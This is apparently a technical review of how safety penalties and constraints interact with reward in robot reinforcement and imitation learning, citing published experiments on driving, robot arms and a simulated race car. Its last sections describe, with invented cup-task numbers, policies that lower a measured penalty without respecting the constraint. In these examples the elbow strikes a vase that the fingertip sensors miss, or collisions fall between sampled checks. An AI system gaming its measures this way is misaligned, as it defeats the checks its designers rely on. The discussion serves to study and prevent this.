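Here κ is the penalty weight. According to the theorem, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum. That multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise if the designer loosened the budget slightly. If the budget is zero, the maximum changes nothing, because costs are never negative, so the familiar reward r − λc already applies this kind of penalty, provided λ is large enough.

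A finite threshold requires a finite multiplier, which may not exist. For example, a robot might have a choice of ever closer paths past the vase, with reward 9 + √p at touch rate p. The ratio of gain to risk is then 1/√p, which grows without bound as p shrinks. The best touch rate under a weight of λ is 1/(4λ²), which is 1 per cent at λ = 5 and 0.01 per cent at λ = 50. As with the squared penalty, it never reaches zero.

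Even where the threshold is finite, nobody knows it beforehand, and a very large κ weakens the guarantee on the algorithm's accuracy. The algorithm evaluates each new policy on states that the previous policy visited, and a second theorem in the paper bounds the worst-case error this causes. The bound is proportional to κ, to the number of constraints, and to the square root of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The paper suggests either raising κ step by step up to a cap or rescaling the reward and cost estimates so that one fixed κ suits several tasks. Its experiments covered simulated locomotion, navigation and multi-agent tasks, but no robot arms.

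Entropy regularisation, a common training technique used in soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, which helps the policy explore. Earlier work had shown that, without this bonus, a large enough finite penalty on failure gives the same optimal policies as a constraint that forbids it. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with failure states that the system must never enter, and shows that no finite penalty gives exactly the same optimal policies as the constraint once the bonus is added.

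The optimal policy in that setting chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value and the temperature α sets the strength of the bonus. A penalty makes an action less likely by lowering q, but the probability never reaches zero. If one of two actions is unsafe and worth 5 less than the other after the penalty, the policy picks it 0.7 per cent of the time at α = 1. If the arm faced that choice on each of 100 steps, about half of all rollouts would include at least one unsafe action. Doubling the gap to 10 lowers the probability to 0.005 per cent per step.

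A simple remedy at deployment is to run the most probable action in each state instead of sampling from the policy. Massiani and colleagues prove that, above a finite penalty, these most probable actions match those of the constrained problem. Their proof covers finite sets of states and actions with deterministic dynamics. A robot arm has continuous joint angles, so for arms the theorem is only a guide. An evaluation should state whether it sampled actions or ran the most probable ones, since the two can have different collision rates.

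### Indifference points in published rewards

The calculation with the shortcut can also run backwards. Given a reward function, one can work out how much risk it tolerates before anyone trains a policy on it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose this as one of eight sanity checks for reward functions. The designer picks a safe default B, a risky attempt that succeeds, C, and a risky attempt that fails, A. With G for the total reward of a rollout, the designer then solves

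G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

for p, the success probability at which taking the risk scores exactly as well as the default. The matching violation probability, 1 − p, is the indifference point. If the attempt is riskier than that, the default scores higher.

For driving, the default is a car that stays parked, success is a completed trip, and failure is a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Suppose a reward function gives 100 for the completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for the crash. Then p is 0.9, so a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has the same expected reward as leaving the car parked. Knox and colleagues convert p into kilometres per collision by multiplying the trip length by p/(1 − p) + 0.5, where the 0.5 accounts for the distance driven before the crash. For a 2-kilometre trip, this gives 9.5 × 2, or one collision every 19 kilometres.

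"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines reward functions from ten publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash than to a car that stays parked. These seven have no indifference point, meaning a crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally, because even a policy that crashes on every trip scores better than not driving. The other two ranked the parked car above the crash, but still scored driving above staying parked at crash rates that no road authority would accept.

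For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated collision rates for American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, whose rate they calculated by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would be acceptable. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the other eight were no safer.

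This kind of check examines the reward function, and a trained car might still drive better or worse than that function implies. Designers also have a practical reason to use mild penalties, because a policy that still drives badly early in training can learn to stay parked if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as driving improves, or begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Either way, the final weight should reflect the risk that people would accept on the road.

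The same check works on the reward that Nguyen Canh and colleagues used for a simulated robot arm, whose penalties are listed in the first section. The arm earns a carrying reward of up to 5 per step for holding the object near its target. On success, it receives the carrying reward once more plus a bonus of about 2.4, and the rollout ends. Running out of steps subtracts 2. A collision with the ground or with the arm itself ends the rollout, but a collision with another object subtracts 1.5 and lets the arm continue.

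Suppose the arm is holding the object just short of the target with one step left, and another object is in the way. While holding the object, the arm gets a reward for being close to it, at most 0.675 under the final weights, in addition to the carrying reward R.

| Last step | Total for the step |
|---|---|
| The arm holds still and runs out of time | At most R − 1.325 |
| The arm finishes and hits the other object | R + 0.9 |
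| The arm finishes without a collision | R + 2.4 |

Finishing with a certain collision scores higher than stopping, so this situation has no indifference point, as with the seven driving rewards. A designer who would accept a collision risk of at most 5 per cent here would have to set the penalty at (2.4 + 1.325)/0.05, or about 75, which is fifty times the published 1.5.

The comparison changes when many steps remain, because the carrying reward is given on every step. Holding the object just outside the target for ten more steps could earn up to 50, which is more than finishing earns with or without a collision. The trained policies nevertheless completed between 70 and 100 per cent of trials, depending on the action and the required precision, so training does not find everything that a reward function favours. It is harder to tell whether the policies learned to accept collisions in exchange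 for reward, because the evaluation metrics are success rate and average reward, and neither counts collisions separately.

Other work also gives contact a low penalty weight. In the camera-based version of a simulated cube-picking task, *GS-Playground* (2026) awards 10 for success and 0.5 for every step without a collision between the hand and the box, so each step of collision forfeits a twentieth of the success reward. That weight may be reasonable if the contact is harmless, but it is unclear from the number alone whether anyone chose it with a risk level in mind.

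### When every weight gives the wrong answer

So far there has usually been a right weight, even if it was hard to find. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for stating constraints directly, gives a small example where no weight works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 (90 degrees), subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is a limit between 0 and 1.

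Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted point is where sin x just reaches the limit. With ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6, or 30 degrees, where the loss cos x is 0.866. If we replace the limit with a penalty of weight λ, we minimise cos x + λ sin x instead. This function is shaped like an arch, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is well within the limit but the loss is 1 instead of 0.866. At λ = 1 the two ends tie. The Lagrange multiplier at the correct answer is 0.577, but using it as a fixed weight gives π/2, because it is below 1.

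Plotting every possible solution as a point, with its violation on the horizontal axis and its task loss on the vertical axis, shows why. All solutions with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and λ sets how steeply that line falls. Minimising the sum means sliding the line down towards the origin for as long as it touches the curve of solutions. When the curve bulges towards the origin, every point on it is the last point of contact for some slope. The points (sin x, cos x) instead form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so the last point of contact is at one of the two ends for every slope.

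Ramirez and colleagues show that minimising a fixed weighted sum can reach only those points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. They add that if the task loss and the constraint functions are convex, and a Lagrange multiplier exists at the constrained optimum, then using the multiplier as the weight makes that optimum a minimiser of the sum. The gripper's speed example meets these conditions, but neural network training rarely does, and checking the shape of the curve around the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

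The same thing can happen with the cup. The wide path earns a reward of 9 and never touches the vase, while the direct path earns 10 and touches it in 20 per cent of rollouts. A new middle path earns 9.2 and touches the vase in 5 per cent of rollouts. The middle path is best for a designer who accepts touches in up to 5 per cent of rollouts.

| Path | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 6 |
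|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Middle | 9.0 | 8.95 | 8.9 |
| Direct | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

The middle path never scores highest, because the direct path scores higher when λ is below 5 and the wide path scores higher when λ is above 5. A small change in the weight around 5 therefore moves the touch rate from 20 per cent to zero. A designer searching for a weight that gives a 5 per cent touch rate would see the rate skip past the target every time and might blame unstable training.

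A policy that takes the direct path in a random quarter of rollouts and the wide path in the rest would do better than the middle path, with an average reward of 9.25 and an average touch rate of 5 per cent. This is why the best policy in a constrained Markov decision process sometimes has to act at random. But no fixed weight makes that mixture the only best policy. At λ = 5, it ties with the wide path, the direct path and every other mixture of the two, so training does not favour it. In any case, few designers would want an arm that sometimes chooses at random to risk touching the vase.

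Penalising only the excess over the limit avoids the difficulty in the cosine example. With ε = 0.5, the function cos x + λ × max(0, sin x − 0.5) has its minimum at the correct 30 degrees once λ reaches about 1.73, three times the multiplier of 0.577. At weights between these two values, a small step over the limit raises the total, but a jump to π/2 lowers it. For a policy with a curved trade-off like this, the multiplier is therefore only a lower bound on the weight that an exact penalty needs. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism, which concerns weights on the constrained quantity itself. Subtracting λc from the reward at every step weights the quantity itself, so their objection applies for any budget above zero.

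### Searching for a set of weights

People mostly set weights by trial and error. Researchers behind eight driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the terms or weights by hand until the trained car behaved acceptably. With one penalty, this may take a few training runs. Each additional penalty needs its own weight, and changing one weight can mean the others have to be adjusted again.

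Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly the search gets harder. In their task, which comes from video games, a character has to reach a goal in an arena, look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. The character receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus small amounts for getting closer, and loses a fixed weight for every step on which it breaks a requirement.

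The team tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. They trained each agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
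| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so almost any weight on it will do. The lava is in the way, so the agent walks through it if the lava weight is too low and stops making progress on the task if the weight is too high. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0, which are ratios of 1 to 20 and 1 to 4. No one could have guessed either ratio from the requirements themselves, which were 90 per cent and 99 per cent.

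Suitable weights may still exist even though all 343 runs failed, because seven values per weight make a coarse grid and reinforcement learning can miss a good policy even when that policy would earn more reward. Someone who knows the task would also search more cleverly than a grid does. But a thorough search can take a long time. Nguyen Canh and colleagues needed about 24 hours to train their simulated arm, so 343 such runs, one after another, would take most of a year, and a grid with seven values for each of their six penalty weights would need many more runs. In the arena, an agent can meet all three requirements and still reach the goal. Roy and colleagues later trained one that did so while meeting five requirements at once, including these three, by using weights that adjusted during training.

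## Imitation learning with a safety penalty

### Demonstrations that break the limit

In imitation learning, the task loss measures distance from recorded actions, so whether it conflicts with a safety penalty depends on the demonstrations. If a person steered the gripper past the vase below the speed limit, a policy that copies the movement exactly brings both the imitation loss and the penalty to zero. If the person went too fast, copying lowers the imitation loss but raises the penalty, and with a fixed squared penalty the policy settles at a speed between the limit and the demonstrated speed.

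One could avoid the conflict by running the demonstrated actions through a safety filter and then cloning the corrected set. Cao and Borrelli point out that this would give exactly the constrained optimum if training could set the action in every state freely. But a real network cannot fit every label, and the squared loss treats errors in both directions equally. Where the corrected speed is 1 decimetre per second, outputs of 0.9 and 1.1 have equal losses, although only 1.1 breaks the limit. This is a particular problem for corrected labels because they lie right on the limit, so any error in the unsafe direction breaks it.

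Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, added a term that penalises errors in the unsafe direction more heavily. The term is −λ log p, where p is a learned classifier's estimate of the probability that the car's next state is safe, meaning the car can still finish from there without leaving the track. The classifier learned from the car's own laps. Every state in a successful lap counted as safe. A failed lap may have been safe until the last corner, so the team discarded any failed-lap states that lay among known safe states.

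The policy drove a simulated car from camera images and completed 50 laps in a row within 80 training epochs, while the same network without the penalty never completed more than 10. The penalised policy averaged 5.67 seconds a lap, compared with the expert's 4.81. The team reports results for only one penalty weight on this task, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from the penalty.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, make the opposite assumption, that demonstrators obey limits nobody has written down and that a separate task reward may conflict with those limits. They therefore train the policy to maximise the reward while limiting how far it departs from the demonstrators' behaviour. The learned policy should enter unsafe states about as often as the demonstrators did. In the cup task, this works well if the demonstrators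 never touched the vase, but if they did, the policy reproduces those touches.

### Dangerous states are rare in the data

The imitation loss is an average over recorded states. Suppose each of the fifty demonstrations of the cup task has 100 steps, and the arm is close to the vase in two of those steps. These 100 states are 2 per cent of the data. A policy that misses by 3 centimetres there and copies everything else perfectly has a mean squared error of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. Another policy, which misses by half a centimetre everywhere, has an error of 0.25. The first policy therefore scores better in training, although it may well knock the vase over.

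A safety penalty averaged over the same states is diluted in the same way, although a larger λ can offset this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task and recommends also checking policies in full rollouts.

Small errors also carry the policy into states that no demonstration covers. The penalty applies only to states in the training data, so a policy can incur zero penalty during training and still collide afterwards. Unlike the imitation loss, however, the penalty needs no expert label, so a designer can compute it for any state whose safety a program can judge, including states that nobody demonstrated.

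The choice of extra training states can also shift the balance between safety and task performance, even when the penalty weights stay the same. *ESCAPE* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a collision-avoidance policy with DAgger. After each collision, one version returned to the start of the episode to collect new training data, while another went back only 15 steps. In hard, cluttered scenes, the version that returned to the start succeeded in 67.9 per cent of trials, compared with 72.9 per cent for the 15-step version. Returning to the start worked best in easy scenes, where near-collisions presumably matter less. Going back 20 steps made the policy too cautious.

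### Correcting one state moves the others

A network uses the same parameters θ in every state, so a safety correction in one state also changes the actions in others. Cao and Borrelli derive the size of this effect to first order. Let rⱼ be the policy's action in state j minus the nearest safe action, which is zero if the action is already safe. The safety loss is

Φ(θ) = (1/2N) Σⱼ ‖rⱼ‖²

Let Gⱼ be the matrix of derivatives of the action in state j with respect to θ. The gradient of the safety loss is then (1/N) Σⱼ Gⱼᵀrⱼ, and a gradient step of size β changes the parameters by

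Δθ = −(β/N) Σⱼ Gⱼᵀrⱼ

To first order, the action in state i changes by GᵢΔθ, so

change in action i ≈ −(β/N) Σⱼ GᵢGⱼᵀrⱼ

The approximation leaves out terms of order β². If each state had its own parameters, GᵢGⱼᵀ would be zero for any two different states and only unsafe actions would change.

A small example is a policy with two parameters, a and b, that sets the gripper's speed to v = a + bx, where x is the gripper's position along its path. The derivatives of v with respect to a and b are 1 and x, so GᵢGⱼᵀ equals 1 + xᵢxⱼ. The training set has three states. The speed is 0.3 too high at x = 1 and safe in the other two states, and β is 0.3.

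| Position x | Excess speed | Change after one safety step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| −2 | 0 | +0.03 |

The correction makes the gripper faster at x = −2, which creates a new violation if the gripper was already moving at the limit there. If the two safe states matched their demonstrations before the correction, they no longer do. The next imitation step pulls them back toward the demonstrations, which raises the speed at x = 1 again.

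### A weighted penalty on a simulated race car

Cao and Borrelli's main experiment involves all of these difficulties. A simulated car has to drive fast around an L-shaped track without straying more than 0.55 metres from the centreline or turning more than 90 degrees from the track's direction. The expert is a controller that keeps replanning a short stretch ahead. It laps in 5.171 seconds but breaks the limits in 31 of 120 test episodes, which means many of the demonstrations are unsafe.

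For each action the policy proposes, the safety filter tries 57 candidates around it and returns the closest safe one. A candidate counts as safe if, after taking it, the car can brake and steer back towards the centreline while staying on a slightly narrowed track for the next 15 predicted steps. When the expert drives with the filter on, all violations disappear and the lap time rises to 5.219 seconds.

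The policy is a network with three hidden layers of 128 units that takes the car's full state as input. It trained with DAgger for 300 epochs. The expert's share of the driving fell by 1 per cent per epoch, and the training buffer held up to 40,000 samples. At each update, the safety loss covered 16 states, half from the current batch and half from a fixed bank of extra states.

For the evaluation, Cao and Borrelli removed the filter and started each trained policy from 120 positions. Each episode lasted up to 80 seconds or 12 laps. Lap times include only the laps completed before the first violation. Most settings used three random seeds and a few used six. Three seeds give 360 episodes per setting.

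| Training method | Violating episodes | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 55/360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24/360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 0.01 | 35/360 (9.7%) | 5.149 s |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 0.1 | 21/360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 1 | 42/360 (11.7%) | 5.159 s |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 10 | 149/720 (20.7%) | 5.209 s |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 100 | 68/360 (18.9%) | 5.203 s |

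Cloning the filtered expert still led to violations, so safe labels alone were not enough. The best penalty weight, λ = 0.1, did slightly better and was faster. But with λ at 10 or 100, the car left the limits more often than a car trained without a penalty.

Part of the high figure at λ = 10 comes from one seed with 73 violating episodes out of 120. The other five seeds still average 12.7 per cent, more than double the rate at λ = 0.1. The three runs at λ = 1 also differed a lot, with 33, 2 and 7 violating episodes. A developer who trained one policy per weight could easily have picked the wrong weight.

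The rule that a squared penalty leaves an excess proportional to 1/λ does not apply here, because the car's safe actions do not form a convex set and training was far from settled at high values of λ. In periodic tests after epoch 200, violations still occurred in an average of 26 to 27 per cent of episodes at λ = 10 and λ = 100.

A plausible explanation is that the large weight made the car worse at driving. In runs of the team's own method, the filter changed the action in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states it checked, or about one of the 16 states in an update. If the same was true here, one or two states could dominate the update at λ = 10, and because all states share the policy's parameters, the correction would also affect states where the filter had not changed the action. Lap times did increase from 5.136 seconds at λ = 0.1 to 5.209 seconds at λ = 10, and a car that corners less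 accurately will leave the track more often.

Cao and Borrelli did not isolate the cause, but two variants of the experiment offer clues. Taking several penalised steps on each batch, with λ still at 10, reduced violations to 41 of 720 episodes (5.7 per cent), so incomplete optimisation was probably part of the problem. Dividing the step size by 1 + λ, as the stability condition for gradient descent suggests, slowed training so much that the policy never learned to drive properly and broke the limits in 271 of 360 episodes. Versions that adjusted λ during training did about as well as a fixed weight, with violations in 13 and 16 per cent of episodes.

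### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli's own method keeps the imitation loss and the safety loss apart. For each batch of data, it works as follows:

1. Take one gradient step on the imitation loss alone.
2. Run the safety filter on the policy's new actions to find the nearest safe action in each state.
3. Take one gradient step that moves the policy's actions towards those safe actions.
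4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had K safety steps, then move on to the next batch.

On the race car, K was log₂(t + 2) rounded down, where t is the epoch, so it grew from 1 to 8 during training. The weight λ scaled the safety steps.

Unlike training on a weighted sum, interleaving computes each safety gradient after the previous step has taken effect, and the imitation loss does not oppose the safety penalty during the safety steps. In the earlier gripper example, the demonstrator moved at 1.5 decimetres per second and the limit is 1. With an imitation step size of 0.1 and a safety step size of 0.5, the equivalent weighted sum has λ = 0.5/0.1 = 5 and leaves an excess speed of 0.083 decimetres per second. Interleaving reduces the excess to 0.045 with one safety step per imitation step, and to 0.0002 with eight.

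Under the theory's conditions, each safety step multiplies the remaining violation by at most q < 1, so K steps leave at most qᴷ of it. If K grows with the logarithm of training time, the remaining violation shrinks towards zero as a power of training time. The table shows the race car results at λ = 10.

| Safety steps per imitation step | Violating episodes | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84/720 (11.7%) | 5.142 s |
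| 1 to 8, with safe actions computed once per batch | 44/720 (6.1%) | 5.142 s |
| 1 to 8, with safe actions recomputed before each step | 7/720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |
| Always 7, with safe actions recomputed before each step | 9/360 (2.5%) | 5.150 s |

The version with 7 violating episodes in 720 was as fast as plain cloning. Recomputing the safe actions helps because a fixed target requires the network to output one particular action in each state, and a network may not be able to match all of these targets at once. With recomputed targets, a state stops contributing to the safety loss as soon as its action is safe, even if the filter first suggested a different one.

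The interleaved method also depends on its weight, but is less sensitive to it. At weights of 1 and below, violations occurred in 137 of 1,080 episodes, and at λ = 0.1 the interleaved policies did worse than the weighted penalty (50 of 360 episodes against 21). At λ = 10 and λ = 100 together, violations occurred in 13 of 1,080 episodes. The weight therefore has to be large enough, but raising it to 100 did no harm in this experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different optimisers for the safety loss. The weighted penalty used Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps according to its recent gradients, while the interleaved safety steps used plain stochastic gradient descent.

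The theory cannot explain the improvement, because its conditions did not hold on the race car. It assumes a fixed dataset, while DAgger keeps adding data, and it requires convex sets of safe actions and exact projections onto them. It also requires each safety step to move the actions mostly in the direction of the needed corrections. Cao and Borrelli found that 88 to 95 per cent of the squared change in the policy's actions fell on states that needed no correction (the figure is a third in the two-parameter gripper example). The actions therefore moved at an angle of about 70 degrees or more to the needed correction, which is too far off for the bound on the distance to the best safe policy to apply.

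The same thing happened in a variant of the double-integrator problem from the previous section, in which the network output a single push instead of a plan of 20 pushes. Only 1.5 per cent of states needed correcting, and extra safety steps no longer brought the policy closer to the optimum.

To find out where the gain came from, Cao and Borrelli trained new policies from scratch on the final data buffer from each of several runs, using plain cloning with no safety loss. Policies trained on the buffers of interleaved runs with seven safety steps broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the 9 of 360 for the interleaved policies themselves. Policies trained on the buffers of plain cloning runs broke them in 110 of 360. Most of the benefit must therefore have come through the data. The safety steps kept the car in safer places while DAgger was collecting states, and the expert's actions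 from those places were safer to copy.

The figure of 110 is twice the 55 of the original cloned policies, so retraining from scratch itself adds some variation. Cao and Borrelli did not repeat the test on buffers from the weighted-penalty runs, which might have shown whether high weights had spoiled the data. Still, the result suggests that interleaving would help less when a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, because the safety steps then cannot influence which states enter the data.

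### Collision penalties on robot arms

*Motion Policy Networks* provides the clearest measurement of the effect of adding a safety penalty for robot arms. Its policy moves a simulated seven-joint arm to a target pose on cluttered tables and in cubbies and dressers. The demonstrations come from a planner, and the team discarded every trajectory with a collision, so the penalty never conflicts with a demonstrated action. The penalty is a hinge loss with no safety margin, so it starts only when a point on the arm enters an obstacle. The policy collided in 0.89 per cent of 1,800 test problems with the penalty and 2.11 per cent without it, or about 16 problems compared with 38.

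Other design choices had effects at least as large. Replacing the imitation loss, which compares the positions of points on the arm, with a squared error in joint angles barely changed success (94.6 per cent instead of 95.3) but raised collisions to 2.39 per cent. A small error in a shoulder joint moves the hand a long way, which the joint-angle loss does not reflect.

The choice of demonstrator mattered most. A policy trained on 6.54 million collision-free trajectories from a different planner collided with its surroundings in 13.8 per cent of problems. The usual policy, trained on half as many demonstrations, collided in 0.94 per cent of the same problems. The team attributes the difference to the second planner's less consistent movements, which make obstacle avoidance harder to learn.

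The usual policy's collision rate rose to 11 per cent on problems that its own demonstrator often could not solve. When the team placed targets inside the table or an object, so that no safe solution existed, the arm collided in 64 per cent of attempts. Training had never included such targets, so the arm had not learned from the penalty to stop short of them.

Chen and colleagues report higher collision rates for their simulated arm, despite the safety margin in their penalty and a demonstrator that never collided. The arm collided in 6 per cent of rollouts in training scenes and 7 per cent in new ones. Part of the problem was the resolution at which the network perceived the scene. With a grid of 40 points per side instead of 160, collisions in new scenes rose to 15 per cent under the same loss. Removing the collision penalty lowered the success rate throughout training. When the team tested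 the earlier Motion Policy Networks method in their scenes, they found collisions in 16 per cent of new ones, so collision rates from different papers are hard to compare.

Few studies of this kind of training vary the penalty weight on real arms. Neither *Motion Policy Networks* nor Chen and colleagues vary the collision weight even in simulation, and Chen and colleagues do not state the weights they used. Both teams demonstrated their policies on a physical arm but did not count collisions. Violations rose unexpectedly at high weights on the race car, and they may or may not do so on a real arm.

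Adding such a penalty also requires a measurement with a usable gradient. Both arm policies had one because their training scenes included the distance from any point to the nearest obstacle. *Keypoint-based Diffusion for Robotic Motion Planning on the NICOL Robot* (2025) leaves collisions out of its loss and says that no suitable differentiable collision checker was available. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gets around a similar problem for mechanical work, which a simulator can compute but usually cannot differentiate. It trains a second network to predict the work from the robot's states and actions, then uses that network's gradient to fine-tune a pretrained camera-based policy.

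Penalties on force have a different problem, because copying a force command does not ensure that the same force reaches the object. In *Ctrl-F* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to command forces by cloning an analytical model. On four of five tasks, the cloned policy did only slightly better than one with no force command. On the fifth, dragging a crate, which needs a nearly constant pull, it succeeded every time. A penalty on commanded force would not measure the force that reaches the object either.

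*FORGE* (2024) instead penalises measured force in the reward, using reinforcement learning for assembly tasks. Without the penalty on excessive force, the nut always slipped out of the gripper in the nut-threading task, so in that case the penalty helped the robot do the task as well as improving safety.

### Diffusion policies and VLAs

Diffusion models, which many recent robot policies use, complicate the penalty further. Such a model turns random noise into a trajectory through a series of small denoising steps. It is trained on demonstrations with noise added, and enough noise pushes even a safe path through obstacles. A penalty that counted every violation in these noisy paths would mostly measure the noise.

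In *Constraint-Aware Diffusion Models for Trajectory Optimization*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) add a loss term that compares constraint violations in the model's output with those in the ground truth. They tested it on a simulated arm moving its hand across a table as fast as possible between obstacles, and on two cars avoiding each other. The term reduced violations compared with an ordinary diffusion model, and the trajectories stayed close to locally optimal ones. A follow-up, *Aligning Diffusion Model with Problem Constraints for Trajectory Optimization* (2025), measures how violations in the training data change as the noise increases.

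A diffusion planner with no safety term can do the task well and still be unsafe. *DiRecT* (2026) reports that a plain diffusion planner completed a simulated obstacle-avoidance task for a robot arm in 96 per cent of 100 trials, but scored only 6 per cent when the safety constraints were counted. Gradient guidance, which steers the trajectory away from violations while the model generates it, raised the score with safety constraints to 88 per cent and task completion to 98 per cent, but took about thirty times as long to compute.

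Work on vision-language-action models (VLAs) likewise tends to put safety outside the imitation loss. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) argues that safety training by reinforcement learning needs carefully labelled data and costly retraining, and often treats safety as a soft objective without firm guarantees. The paper's method uses a filter at run time instead. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) adjusts actions while the VLA generates them. At each denoising step, it predicts the gripper's path and, if it would hit a known obstacle, makes the smallest change to the planned actions that avoids the collision.

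*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach on a real mobile robot that learns household tasks from a single video of a person. The robot considers several motions close to the person's and carries out the one with the lowest predicted risk. The predictions come from networks trained in simulation to recognise dangers such as collisions and excessive force. If no motion looks safe, the robot backs up and tries another way, for instance with a different grasp.

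Some designs combine copying and collision penalties in one objective and manage the conflict between them through the order of training. *VLA-Stem* (2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small second policy by reinforcement learning. Its reward has a term for completing the task, a term for staying close to the motion the VLA outputs, and a penalty of 1 for every collision, with weights that change from stage to stage. The policy first learns to follow the VLA in scenes without obstacles, and obstacles are added in the second stage.

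*LeLaN* (2024) trains a robot to drive to an object named in an instruction, and uses the same training order for a related reason. Its collision-avoidance term, which trains the policy to imitate another navigation model, can push the robot away from the object it is supposed to reach. The team trained the policy to reach objects before adding the avoidance term, and this order preserved its ability to reach them.

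## Lowering the measured penalty without respecting the constraint

If a penalty misses some violations, raising its weight can make the robot less safe.

Suppose again that the arm in the cup task has contact sensors only in its fingertips, and that training can produce three paths. On the wide path, the arm never touches the vase. On the direct path, the fingertips touch it in 20 per cent of rollouts. On the third path, the fingertips never touch it, but the elbow hits it in 30 per cent of rollouts. (All numbers for the cup task are invented.)

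| Path | Task reward | Measured touch rate | True touch rate | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 9.0 | 0% | 0% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Direct | 10.0 | 20% | 20% | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Elbow | 9.5 | 0% | 30% | 9.5 | 9.5 |

When λ rises from 1 to 5, the elbow path replaces the direct path as the highest-scoring one. The measured touch rate falls from 20 per cent to zero, while the true touch rate rises to 30 per cent. The wide path does not score highest at any weight.

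### Collisions between checks

Many programs check a path for collisions only at waypoints, which are sampled positions along it, so they can miss collisions in between. Guthrie (2023) gives an example in *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance*. A simulated car, 5 metres long, has to travel 100 metres in 10 seconds with as little accelerating and steering as possible, and a thin wall stands in its way. The planner divides the trip into 13 steps, so the car covers about 7.7 metres per step. A hard constraint, rather than a weighted penalty, requires the car to be clear of the wall at every step. The plan puts the car on one side of the wall at one step and on the other side at the next, so the car drives straight through. When an obstacle is too wide to skip, the car cuts through its corner between two steps.

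Collision checks for robot arms can also miss what happens between sampled points. *FACTO* (2026) points out that sparse waypoints leave out the motion between them, so safety depends on how densely the planner samples. *A Method for Multi-Robot Asynchronous Trajectory Execution in MoveIt2* (2023) reports that collisions went undetected when its software compared robots only at the timestamps of a trajectory. The software was changed to use an adjustable time step, which the paper acknowledges can still miss collisions.

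If a program checks for collisions only at intervals, the penalty can make hitting a vase faster look safer in training. Suppose the program checks every 0.1 seconds whether the gripper overlaps the vase, and the gripper's path overlaps it for 6 centimetres. At 0.3 metres per second, the gripper moves 3 centimetres between checks, so about two checks register the collision. At 2 metres per second, it moves 20 centimetres between checks, so the chance that any check registers the collision is only 30 per cent, or zero if the robot times the collision to fall between checks.

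### Commands and executed motion

Many policies output a target position, and a separate controller pulls the arm towards it, roughly like a spring. If the penalty is calculated from the target, it may not reflect what the arm does. For example, the policy could command a point 1 centimetre short of the vase, and the arm could overshoot by 2 centimetres and hit it. A jerk penalty on successive commands has a similar weakness. If the policy sends the same distant target at every step, the penalty is zero, but the controller accelerates the arm hard.

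*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) trains a four-legged robot with penalties on both the commands and the resulting motion. One term penalises abrupt changes in the commands, and others penalise acceleration of the joints and feet. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related error on a real arm, which effects such as friction can leave short of its commanded pose. Both papers describe ways to narrow the gap between commanded and actual motion, not a policy that exploited it.

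### Averages and penalties that level off

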